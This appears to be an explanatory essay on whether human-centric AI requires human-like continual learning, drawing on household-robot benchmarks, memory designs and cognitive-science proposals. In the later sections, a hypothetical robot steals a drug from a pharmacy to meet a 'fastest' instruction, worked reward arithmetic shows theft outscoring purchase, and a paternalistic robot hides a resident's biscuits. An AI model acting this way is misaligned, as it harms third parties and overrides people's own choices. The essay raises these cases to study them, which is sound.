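# Must AI learn like humans to be human-centric?

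## What do "human-centric", "human-like" and "continual learning" mean?

Human-centric AI is AI that is built and judged by how well it serves the people who use it and the people it affects. Some researchers hold that AI can only be human-centric if it also learns as humans do, gradually, from few examples, during ordinary activity and often from other people. By contrast, developers mostly train the leading systems of 2026 on enormous collections of text and other data, then release them in a fixed state. Other researchers reply that AI does not need to learn like a person to serve people, that it cannot learn that way, or that nobody should want it to. Much of this disagreement arises because writers use a few key words in different senses.

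### A newcomer in the house

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test for household robots with 750 scored episodes, opens with a resident who remarks that it is raining while tying their shoes by the door. Whether the robot should fetch an umbrella depends on what the resident has said before. If they explained on an earlier wet morning that they cycle to work and want their rain jacket, the robot should bring the jacket instead. If they said that they drive, it should probably stay where it is.

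Other episodes are harder than the one about rainwear. In one, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from Aria, his fiancée, and when Aria asks about it the robot must not reveal it, hint at it or lie. One simulated family celebrates the Korean Lunar New Year and serves elders before children. *EgoAsk* (2026), a project on teaching household robots, adds knowledge about belongings: who owns what, how a robot should treat other people's things, where each object goes, and which objects have emotional value. An assistant that joins an office must likewise learn whose calendar it may rearrange without asking and which client hates phone calls.

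Knowing the rule is sometimes not enough. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a robot in a real home that reminded a boy about his screen time while he and a friend were reading a book.

Four terms help distinguish the things such an assistant lacks. *Common sense* is the mostly unstated knowledge and judgment about things, people and situations that everyday life requires. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes where a resident falls ill and a drinking glass starts turning up on the bedroom nightstand. A person who saw the glass there for several days might well guess that somebody was unwell.

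A *social norm* is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as informal rules that can shape behaviour even when unwritten, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. A norm may hold across a country or within a family.

A *need* is what a person requires to live or do well, and a *preference* is what the person chooses or asks for. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree. They conflict when a resident with a garlic allergy asks a robot for the ingredients of aglio e olio, a pasta dish made with garlic. Under Kim and colleagues' scoring rules, the robot should offer a version without garlic and must never bring the garlic.

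### Four ideas that run together

Someone who calls for more "human" AI may have any of four things in mind:

- **Human-centric AI** serves the people who use it or feel its effects.
- **Human-level AI** performs as well as people do at some task. A system that could do or learn the whole range of human cognitive tasks would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
- **AI with human-like behaviour** responds as people respond, hesitations and mistakes included.
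- **AI with human-like learning** gains its competence by a process that resembles the human one.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists but does not work the way a biologist thinks. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) calls its success undoubted but says nobody should expect such systems to reveal anything of interest about human cognition. The paper also discusses developmental robotics, in which robots such as the iCub are designed to go through stages of learning modelled on those of children and animals. These robots learn in a human-like way, but they are still used for experiments, not for help around the house.

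Human-like behaviour can also work against people. A fraudster can use a voice clone that sounds exactly like a worried nephew to deceive his aunt over the phone. The household robot might learn the rain-jacket rule from one remark, as a new housemate would, and then pass everything it has learned about the family to an insurance company.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between human-level and human-like most closely. It calls a system human-level if it scores as well as people or better, and human-like if it is unsure where people are unsure, errs where they err, and varies in its answers as a population does. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods unlike people's may be only human-level, while one that makes typically human mistakes may be human-like even though its overall score is lower.

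They borrow another distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical material that carries out those steps. A system can be like humans at one of these levels without being like them at the others. Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by behaviour alone, leaving out how the system came to behave that way. A machine could therefore pass every test of human-like judgment under their definition, even if it had learned from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

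"Human-centric" has competing meanings. Under Recital 6 of the EU's AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu titles *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, AI should be a tool for people, with human well-being as its ultimate aim. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2025) identifies four themes in definitions from universities, companies and regulators: supporting human skills without displacing them or violating rights; building systems that carry human values, including explainability and transparency; using human behaviour as the benchmark for AI; and studying AI with the methods of psychology. Only the third requires AI to resemble humans, but it often appears alongside the others. *An overview of research on human-centered design* (Yue and Shyu, 2023) lists AI that mimics human intelligence as one kind of human-centred AI, alongside AI that improves well-being and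 AI that reflects human values.

Guest's own proposal defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour, whether or not the artefact resembles a human. Guest then asks how the relationship affects the person. The artefact may replace the labour harmlessly, enhance the person's abilities, or displace them. The same device can affect people differently: a numerate adult loses very little by using a calculator, but a child who always uses one to add may never learn how. Guest classes essay-writing language models, image generators and companion chatbots all as displacement, a harsh verdict that many of their users would dispute. Those users could still accept Guest's method, which is to judge a system by its effect on people, regardless of how human-like it is.

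Ying and colleagues do see a use for such scores in some tasks. They asked 117 people to answer questions from nine established tests of social and moral judgment, using a sample of 30 items from each. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, slightly worse than a coin flip. They argue that what people think is the only answer key for questions like these, so the fair comparison is with the full distribution of human answers. They also expect people to work more easily with a machine whose reasoning they can predict. Where a task has a standard of correctness, as in proving theorems or predicting protein structures, copying human errors may do harm. Both kinds of question come up in a household, such as whether a joke at dinner went too far and whether the gas is on.

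### How developers make a language model

Most of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and, increasingly, robots. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The weights encode nothing useful at first, and everything the model can do comes from adjusting them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

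The first stage is pre-training. The network predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but does not yet work well as an assistant.

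Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly or a sum is right.

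Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and tools, and release the result. After that, the weights normally don't change. The model uses them to compute its replies in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't alter them. Developers issue updates, often by fine-tuning the model again or connecting it to databases of recent facts, but they decide when to update it and what to include. A household robot that runs on such a model therefore arrives with a lot of general information about families but none about the family it will serve.

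### Three places to put what is new

When the resident says "bring me my rain jacket", the information can end up in three places.

The remark can stay in the *current input*, the text and images the model is processing at that moment, which engineers call the context window. Models adapt to this input immediately and without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. But the window has a limited length, a very long input dilutes the model's attention, and the model loses access to the remark once it drops out of the window.

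It can go into *external memory*, meaning notes, files or records that the system stores outside the weights and reads back later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies memory by where information persists, so a note that the system copies from a database into the model's input still counts as external. Writing to external memory takes little compute, and a person can inspect, correct or delete an entry. But the system still has to find the right entry when it needs it. An old note can drop so far down the search results that the system never reads it again, which amounts to forgetting even though the note still exists.

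Or it can go into the *weights*, through more training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the place that takes the most resources to write to and the most stable to recall from, since the model needs no lookup to use what they contain. But nobody can easily find where the network stores the jacket rule, or remove the rule when the resident buys a car. New training can also damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

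Kim and colleagues used all three. In one version of their robot, the model read the full text of every earlier scene as part of its input. In another, it searched a memory of stored facts instead, which raised its average success rate from 67.0% to 77.4%, although it did slightly worse in one of the three households. Separately, they fine-tuned the weights of a smaller model on social situations from outside the test. Its success rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9%, mostly because it became better at carrying out its decisions. The training gave that model general skill at acting in a home, but it still had to get the details of each household from memory.

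What a system writes into its external memory also matters. In a simulation by Wang and Srivastava, a robot had to find objects in homes where one resident's routine changed with illness and recovery. Models that could read the raw record of past sightings picked the right room first about 85% of the time, compared with 76% or 77% for models that kept only their own written summaries. A simple rule that used no language model and checked the most recently seen locations first scored 82%. A summary's writer has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter later, and these summaries recorded where objects such as a glass went but left out that anyone was ill.

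### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning is gaining competence from a sequence of experiences without losing what was learned before. In its classical form, the problem is how to update a model's weights as tasks arrive one after another. When task *k* arrives, the data from earlier tasks are gone or scarce. If L₁ is the model's expected error on task 1, L₂ its expected error on task 2 and so on, the aim is to keep the sum L₁ + L₂ + … + L*ₖ* low, even though the model can practise freely only on task *k*. For the household robot, task 1 might be the family's normal week and task 2 the week of the illness. The robot fails by this measure if it masters the sick-week routine but can no longer find anything once everyone is well.

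Hou and colleagues point out that the classical form assumes that learning happens in a training stage before release, that its results are stored in the weights, and that gradient-based optimisation, the small weight adjustments described above, puts them there. They propose a wider meaning that also covers change after release and change in the memory, skills and instructions around a model. The change still has to persist, so a model that thinks longer about one hard question and then carries on as before has not learned in this sense, even if its answer is good.

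Researchers disagree about whether the wider meaning of continual learning is too broad. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent with frozen weights that kept an external memory of verdicts and corrections on its past work. With one underlying model, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version whose reference material never changed. To researchers who see continual learning as a problem for the whole system, the frozen weights hardly matter. Hou and colleagues are stricter and reserve the term for a system that updates its own abilities through its own experience. By their definition, if an assistant improves because a person keeps rewriting its rule file, the person is doing the learning.

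## What is the argument that AI must learn like humans?

Proponents have scattered the argument across position papers, interviews and company literature, and most of them defend only the part that interests them. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. AI is useful to people only if it meets their needs, respects their norms and copes with ordinary situations.
2. Much of what this takes is local, changing and unwritten.
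3. AI must therefore learn it on the spot, from few examples.
4. Systems that developers train once on large datasets cannot do this.
5. Human-like learning is the way to do it.

If all five hold, AI has to learn like humans to be human-centric. The rain jacket is a good example because the resident may mention the bicycle only once, and a new housemate would remember it, but the robot's weights will not change.

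These premises are different kinds of claim. Premise 1 is mostly conceptual, since it spells out what "useful to people" means for an assistant. Premises 2 and 4 are empirical. Premise 2 is about homes and offices, while Premise 4 is about machines, so the answer to it may change with the next software release. Premise 3 is an inference that depends on the unstated assumption that nobody could supply the knowledge in another way. Premise 5 is a mixture. Experiments can show that human-like learning works, but calling it *the* way rules out every alternative, and people would first have to agree on what counts as human-like.

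### What an assistant has to understand

In *Personal Dynamic Memories are Necessary to Deal with Meaning and Understanding* (2020), the AI researcher Luc Steels ties human-centric AI directly to a change in technology. He says a human-centric system should work from its users' goals and intentions, and from meanings rather than past patterns alone. It should explain its reasoning, take advice, and use the full meaning of natural language. It should also monitor its own decisions, repair its failures, model what other people know and want, and reflect the ethical standards society expects of people and organisations. Steels calls the dominant approach "machine-centric" because its practitioners pursue high benchmark scores with the aim of replacing people at the task.

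Driving is one example of what Steels means by understanding. A driver has to work out why the car behind is honking, whether the woman with the pushchair has seen the car coming, and why everybody is slowing down. Steels's main example is a poster, once used in French and Belgian schools, that shows a family at a restaurant table. In 2020 Google's image-recognition software could outline the people in it. A human viewer also notices an empty chair with a plate in front of it and a napkin over its back, and infers that somebody is missing. The viewer guesses that it is the child's mother, and spots a door marked "lavabo" that she has probably gone through.

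Steels thinks people make sense of a new scene with a "personal dynamic memory", a store of narratives about past experiences. The mind analyses the scene, uses old narratives to build a new one that explains it, and adds the result to the store, sometimes revising older entries. In Steels's view, neural networks alone are not enough because they capture which things occur together and only indirectly what they mean, and hand-written symbols and rules are not enough because nothing connects them to the world. Steels wants to combine the two around this memory, but admits that how to organise the memory is the most critical unsolved problem.

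In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) argue that mainstream AI systems lack common sense and have poor social alignment because they do not learn from their own experience in the world. They give the example of Macer, a fictional toddler who is building a tower of blocks when his father walks to the hall closet with his arms full of wrapped presents. Macer gets up and opens the door. To do the same, a machine would have to recognise that the father has a plan, that he needs both hands for the packages, that some will fall if he frees a hand, and that it could open the door itself. Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues make a related argument about visual common sense, and Zhu would go further by giving machines their own values to act on.

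A critic can object to premise 1 because plenty of AI, such as AlphaFold, which helps biologists, is useful without understanding anyone. Steels concedes this for a large and growing class of applications and limits the complaint to those that "touch on human lives". With that limit, the premise is hard to deny, but it then concerns only what the assistant does. A robot that helps a resident get the right jacket has served the resident, whatever process it used. Steels also wants a particular kind of inner process.

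A second weakness of the examples is that neither the restaurant nor the closet involves much local knowledge. An empty chair with a napkin over it means an absent diner in most restaurants, and people with full arms need help with doors everywhere. People have written a great deal about restaurants and doors, so a system could in principle learn this general common sense from a huge collection of text and images before it entered a home. The case for premise 2 rests on more mundane local facts, such as who cycles, who is allergic to garlic and what Aria must not find out.

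### Why nobody can load it in advance

*Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019) makes a more general case for learning on the spot. A learner in the physical world cannot be everywhere at once or know beforehand everything that will matter. The paper adds that a learner that could do so would hardly need to learn at all.

In this argument, a cumulative learner tries to combine each new piece of information with what it already knows, whether or not the two agree. The robot should connect the rain-jacket remark to the bicycle in the hall and to the weather forecast, and when the resident buys a car, it should revise everything that depended on the bicycle. In the most demanding version, the learner must improve its model *m* of the world using only *m* and a new piece of data *d*, without going back to earlier data. Ordinary training is at the other extreme, with all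 the data available at any time.

They add that such a learner is always on, with no separate training phase, and that nobody tells it when one task ends and another begins. It is unclear, for example, whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, or from playing doubles, squash, or a game against a child. Classical continual learning assumes that someone has already separated the tasks, but nobody does this in a household, where an illness gradually gives way to recovery.

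They write about AGI and recommend their own systems, NARS and AERA. They say NARS can accept any content at any time, provided it comes in a format NARS can recognise, which is a demanding condition in a kitchen.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that a bigger training set would not help because real-life data are heavy-tailed and keep changing. In heavy-tailed data, rare cases are so numerous that some are always new. And because the data keep changing, developers who collected every household conversation up to Monday would still miss the allergy that a doctor diagnoses on Tuesday.

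The reasoning so far is good, but it shows only that the information has to arrive after training, not how. The family could fill in a questionnaire when the robot is delivered, the robot could ask, or the developer could send an update every night. Proponents can answer that being told is also a way of learning. This would be consistent, since Steels wants machines that take advice, an idea that goes back to John McCarthy in 1958. But then a machine that writes "cycles to work" in a file and reads it back has also done some on-the-spot learning, which makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy than its proponents seem to intend.

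The requirement that AI learn "from few examples" is easier to defend. A resident may face only a handful of wet mornings in a month and will not tolerate a thousand mistakes about umbrellas while an AI learns. Office work also provides few examples, a point the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pressed in essays on AI at work.

### Internal and external intelligence

Peter Voss, who runs the company Aigo.ai, and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović make the most sweeping attack on systems that developers train once. Their paper *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) distinguishes *external* from *internal* intelligence. With external intelligence, a programmer or data scientist works out how to solve a problem and builds the solution into the machine. The machine's abilities are relatively fixed, and improvements come from outside. With internal intelligence, the machine acquires knowledge and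 skills itself, builds on them, and adapts when circumstances or goals change. For example, a robot relies on external intelligence if an engineer gives it the rule "cyclists want jackets", but it has some internal intelligence if it works that out from one wet morning.

The distinction leads to what Voss and Jovanović call the "narrow AI trap". A team may want to build a general learner, but its funders want results and its rivals publish benchmark scores. The engineers can raise their score fastest by solving the problem themselves and building the solution into the machine, but this doesn't make the machine better at learning. Voss and Jovanović think even projects with a good theory and enough money fall into this trap.

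They placed this argument in a history from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which divides AI into three waves. Hand-written rules dominated until about 2010 and produced the chess computer Deep Blue. Statistical learning took over around 2012, with neural networks, huge datasets and eventually ChatGPT. The third wave, which they described as still in its infancy, is supposed to bring real-time learning, learning from few examples, high-level reasoning and explanations. Their candidate for it is the cognitive architecture, a design that tries to put all the structures of a human-level mind into one system. DARPA's scheme classifies research and forecasts the next wave, but it gives no evidence that the forecast will come true. They conceded that no cognitive architecture had yet shown enough commercial promise for wide adoption.

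Voss and Jovanović made their claims about language models in August and September 2023, when GPT-4 was a few months old. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that such models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements, partly because the models' knowledge comes from pre-training, not interaction. Their second paper, *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), adds that a model's vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words and ideas, stay the same while people use it. Another reason they gave was that models built on correlations lack robust reasoning. A model might have either flaw without the other, so one with frozen weights might still reason very well.

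The second paper also reports a test in which the company gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones (Tina wants a dog and a cat, then only a cat), and asked 737 questions about them. Aigo's own system scored 88.89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%. GPT-4's score seems to reflect a breakdown in the procedure more than its ability to learn, and Voss and Jovanović write that it was unable to perform the test. They sensibly recommend in the same paper that an outside party develop such benchmarks, because builders are tempted to test what their system can already do, but they did not follow that recommendation here.

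Voss has a commercial stake in the conclusion. Voss writes in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* that a design called INSA has solved the technical problems that held back earlier cognitive architectures. *Beyond LLMs* (2026), FUTO's notice for a February talk, describes the Aigo engine as a commercial success on its way to full human-level intelligence. Voss's stake is a reason to want independent measurements, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

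Researchers with no product to sell have made the same complaint about frozen models. In the University of Rochester interview *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human* (2025), Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who works on continual learning, said the knowledge of language models such as GPT-4 is "effectively frozen after training". He added that these models typically don't detect gaps in their knowledge and rarely ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. For a household assistant, failing to ask may matter as much as the frozen weights, since asking is one of the easiest ways to learn a family's habits.

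In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues used even stronger wording, writing that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. They also described what amounts to external intelligence, writing that developers have outsourced learning to human experts who collect the data, choose the training recipe and rebuild the model when it no longer fits.

Premise 4 is vulnerable because the word "systems" is ambiguous. The premise holds for the weights, but if "systems" means the whole assistant, a critic can point to the simulated household robot that did better with a searchable memory. Proponents then have to explain why that is not learning, or why it is not enough. Thórisson and colleagues have a partial answer, since a note stored on its own in a file has not been combined with anything.

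### What would count as learning like a human

The final premise depends on what "human-like" covers, and its supporters give different lists. Voss and Jovanović list twelve requirements for general intelligence, about half of which concern learning. The system must learn objects, actions and sequences, along with their context, incrementally and in real time. It must form new concepts and analogies, attach words to concepts, change or unlearn what it knows, and pick up skills by imitation, exploration, trial and error or instruction. The other requirements are recognition from partial input, abstract reasoning (including about other minds), control over its own thinking, problem-solving by search, short- and long-term memory, and selective attention.

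Voss and Jovanović do not require the machine to have a human body. In what they call the "Helen-Hawking" model, after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, a machine needs human-level cognition but not human senses or dexterity. Keller was deaf and blind, Hawking could barely move, and both did outstanding intellectual work. A screen, a keyboard and a mouse might therefore be enough. The comparison is shaky, though, because Keller explored the world by touch and Hawking had an able body until early adulthood. Voss and Jovanović also mention that the machine may be limited by its lack of depth perception, which blind people get through touch and sound.

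Stefik and Price disagree with them about the role of the body. They retell a story from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose student Andrej Karpathy was demonstrating a program that wrote captions for photographs. The program captioned a picture of a bronze statue in a Spanish plaza "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building". Stefik and Price think people laugh at this because they have played with toy animals, ridden wooden horses and walked past statues, and they want machines to gain such experience through bodies of their own. They also admit that robots trained this way had not passed the abilities of a pre-toddler.

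The most precise account of human-like learning is Pat Langley's, and it needs no body at all. Langley (2022), in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, challenges AI researchers to build systems that reproduce seven characteristics of human behaviour, and argues that these offer better ways to acquire expertise than statistics over massive training sets. A summary that Langley wrote for a workshop that September lists six features:

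- What people learn comes in separate mental units.
- They combine these units as needed when they act.
- They acquire the units one at a time.
- They process one experience at a time, and learn while performing.
- What they already know guides how they interpret something new.
- They learn each unit quickly, from a small number of cases.

Langley illustrates the case with mathematics and driving. School arithmetic shows how the features fit together. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) counts 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 facts in the addition table from 1 to 10, treating 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one. Adding two large numbers also requires the skills of lining up the digits, adding each column and carrying the tens. A child who lacks only carrying needs a lesson on carrying, and the child's other skills stay the same. A new skill is quick to learn because it is small and the others are already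 in place.

There is also a technical reason such learners can manage with little data. *Rapid Learning in Machines* (Haugh, Langley and Shapiro, 2021) contrasts programs that search for a model's structure, such as a set of rules, with programs that search for its parameter values, as deep learning does. One example can eliminate many candidate rules at once, but it barely changes a network with billions of adjustable weights if the adjustments are small enough to leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact.

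Some programs already learn in the way Langley describes. Langley names four, from Cobweb (1987), which sorts cases into categories without being told the answers, to a 2018 system that learns visual categories. More recently, *SMTB* (2026) describes simulated pupils that learn from tutoring software without any language model, often with only 12 or fewer practice problems. But tutoring software breaks a subject into steps and gives support at each one, and families don't teach their robots that way.

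The driving example is less straightforward. In the popular version, as the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* summarizes it, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train for years on billions of miles of data. The post takes Steven Byrnes to be arguing from this gap, but he replied that the comparison is "apples-and-oranges", because the teenager also brings a lifetime of experience. By the first lesson, the teenager has spent some sixteen years learning how objects move and what pedestrians do.

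Kanan would count those years as part of the method. Infants master basic motor control before they walk, and walk before they run or take up gymnastics, and each skill makes the next one easier. Kanan's laboratory wants AI to learn in this cumulative way, which he says today's language models don't do and aren't properly tested for. Dupoux and colleagues also draw on how children learn. A toddler with a new toy decides whether to poke at it, copy a friend, follow a parent's instructions or daydream about it. They propose a machine with one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them.

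Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, puts more weight on what a learner starts with. His *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) contrasts "scaling up", in which developers feed a simple learner ever more data, with "growing up", in which intelligence develops from a mind that can already build models of the world. He describes such a mind in Bayesian terms, as one that updates its prior beliefs with new evidence.

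A calculation with invented numbers shows how one example can be enough. Suppose a robot arrives believing that 30% of people are "jacket people", who take a rain jacket on nine wet mornings out of ten, while everybody else takes one on one wet morning out of ten. It sees the resident take a jacket once. The probability that this is a jacket person becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

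Fast learning depends on a good prior. A single morning raised the robot's estimate that this is a jacket person from 30% to 79%. If the robot had started out thinking that only one person in a thousand was a jacket person, the same morning would have left its estimate below 1%.

Tenenbaum's best-developed example is about towers of blocks. A model by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, runs it forward in a rough physics simulation, and predicts human judgments about whether the tower will fall, without any training on that task. The same simulation predicts whether people expect more red or more yellow blocks to drop when somebody bumps the table. But cognitive scientists wrote at least part of such models by hand, as Tenenbaum acknowledges, so by Voss and Jovanović's standard much of the intelligence is external. To address this, Tenenbaum's group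 uses a language model to retrieve relevant background knowledge and write a small world model for each new situation.

The language model in that design has learned from a vast amount of text, as premise 4 describes, and it supplies the background knowledge that makes quick inference possible. Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", and recommends growing up as another bet alongside it, which is a weaker claim than premise 5. The Bayesian formula also doesn't specify where a good prior must come from. People get one from evolution and childhood, and a machine might get one from pre-training.

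## Must AI understand human needs and social norms, or have needs itself?

The first premise of the argument, that AI has to meet people's needs and respect their norms, can mean three things. In the weakest version, a system must *act* as needs and norms require. A washing machine does this when it keeps its door locked while the drum is full of hot water, although nothing inside it represents a person. In a stronger version, a system must *represent* needs and norms, holding information about them and using it to decide what to do. The household robot does this if it leaves out the garlic because its memory contains the resident's allergy. In the strongest version, a system must *have* needs or social motives of its own. Such a robot would keep Theo's slideshow secret because it wanted Theo to go on trusting it.

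Only the strongest version requires the machine to resemble a person internally. Writers on the subject often move from the first version to the third without saying so.

### A robot at the pharmacy

Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, imagines a sick person who sends a robot to fetch a prescription drug as quickly as possible. The robot goes straight to the pharmacy, walks behind the counter, takes the drug and comes home. This is robbery, but it follows the instruction in the least time and for the least money.

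Riedl calls this a commonsense goal failure. The patient left part of the goal unstated because another person would have filled it in. Riedl blames the human operator, which seems harsh on a sick person who said what anybody would say to a neighbour. The robot's designers had a much better chance of preventing the theft.

The missing knowledge is mostly procedural. Riedl distinguishes declarative common knowledge, such as which side of the road cars drive on, from procedural knowledge, such as that a waiter doesn't bring the bill until somebody asks. At a pharmacy, customers stay on their side of the counter, wait their turn, hand over the prescription and pay. A robot that knew this sequence and gave it enough weight would not need a concept of theft to avoid stealing.

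Brent Harrison and Riedl tried this in 2016 with software agents that learned from written stories. The agents earned reward for following the usual course of stories about an errand. Since most stories about shops include paying, the agents learned to pay, even though stealing was faster and cheaper.

To illustrate such a reward with invented numbers, suppose a robot loses one point for every minute and every dollar it spends. Stealing the drug takes 10 minutes and costs nothing, so it scores −10. Buying it takes 20 minutes and costs $15, so it scores −35, and the robot steals. If the robot also earns 10 points each for waiting, handing over the prescription and paying, buying rises to −5 and the robot buys. But if a long queue makes buying take an hour, its score falls to −45 and the robot steals again. Most people treat paying as a condition of taking the medicine, however long the queue.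 To get the same behavior from a robot, a designer who rewards following a norm with bonus points has to make the bonus very large or rule out stealing altogether.

Riedl wrote in 2019 that machines had little procedural knowledge. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of it from text, and paying at the counter is the custom in pharmacies almost everywhere, so this theft has become an easy case. Riedl concluded that human-centred AI has to understand people's expectations and help people understand it, but does not have to think like a human, and that conclusion has held up well. Bystanders can easily make sense of a robot that queues and pays, however it works inside.

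### When people ask for something other than what they need

Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins (2022) want designers to make needs a distinct part of AI systems. They include the needs of organisations and societies as well as those of individuals, and they distinguish needs from *satisfiers*, the particular things that meet them. For example, carrots, rice and pizza are satisfiers of the need for nutrition. One satisfier can meet several needs, and one need may require several satisfiers.

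The distinction helps a robot find alternatives. If the oven breaks, a robot that represents the need for a meal can suggest rice, while one that has stored only "wants pizza" cannot. The distinction also helps explain how a system can give people exactly what they ask for and still fail them. The patient's request left out the payment, and the resident who asked for aglio e olio had overlooked an allergy. A lonely resident who asks for another hour of videos has named a satisfier, perhaps a poor one, since a visit from a friend might do more good.

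Human and Watkins propose that developers state which needs a system is for, build those needs into how it makes decisions, and check afterwards whether it met them. For the second step, they point to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulas for the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency. Applied to dinner, the probability of necessity is the chance that a resident who ate carrots and was well nourished would have been poorly nourished without them. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a resident who didn't eat carrots and was poorly nourished would have been well nourished with them. A system that only finds patterns in past orders could detect that the resident often buys carrots, but that pattern isn't enough to work out either probability.

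They also want designers to consider needs at several levels, because serving one person can harm others. For example, a large language model's answers help many individuals, but training it may take an enormous amount of electricity. People and technology also shape each other. A recommendation engine influences what its users come to want, and may create new needs.

So far this is a research programme without a working system. Human and Watkins acknowledge that scholars have no agreed definition of needs and no settled way to measure whether they have been met. A needs-aware assistant would also have to know a lot about people's health, habits and relationships. Human and Watkins mention "needs-mining", searching social media and other data for signs of what users need, and many users would object to that.

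A larger worry is paternalism. A robot that hides the biscuits because it has decided the resident needs to lose weight is also acting on a perceived need. The garlic case is easier because the harm may be serious and the resident would probably welcome the reminder. This suggests that in ordinary cases the robot can point out a need the person seems to have overlooked, but should leave the decision to them.

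### Staying uncertain about what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead wants machines to learn what people want from how they behave, and to remain uncertain about it. The formal version is an *assistance game* between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on a quantity θ that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, at least well enough to act on it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities whenever the person does something, such as making a request, frowning, correcting the robot or reaching for the off switch.

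The robot has a reason to ask when it is uncertain. Suppose it is 80% sure that the resident wants the rain jacket. Bringing a jacket the resident wants earns 10 points, bringing an unwanted one loses 10, and asking loses 1 because questions are a nuisance.

- If the robot simply brings the jacket, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.
- If it asks first, and brings the jacket only when the resident says yes, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points.

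So the robot asks. Above 90% certainty, it would bring the jacket without asking. At 95%, for example, bringing the jacket is worth 9 points and asking is worth 8.5. At the pharmacy, a robot with any serious doubt about whether its owner would accept a theft has a lot to lose by guessing wrong, so it would buy the drug or call its owner.

The game doesn't require the robot to learn in a particular way, or to have a childhood, a body or emotions. The robot's starting probabilities could come from pre-training, and after it arrives, it could record what it learns about the resident in a file of notes.

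The weak point is the link between what people do and what they want. A robot that assumes people always choose what is best for them will conclude from the pasta request that the resident wants garlic. It has to allow for forgetfulness, habit and temptation, but then the same behaviour has several possible explanations. Somebody who eats crisps every night may love them or may be trying to give them up. To separate preferences from needs, the robot therefore has to judge when people's behaviour is a mistake.

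Norms cause another difficulty because they are not one person's preferences. The patient might not care whether the pharmacist gets paid. A robot that considers everyone has to weigh the pharmacist's wishes against the patient's, and the basic two-player game has no method for doing this.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Needs-aware AI and assistance games both assume that a machine can represent what people expect of one another. Researchers have tested this assumption for everyday norms, and language models predict surprisingly well what the average American would say.

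Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 people in the United States rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

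The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models had the easier task of estimating the average. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models in that study still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when estimating a whole population's views.

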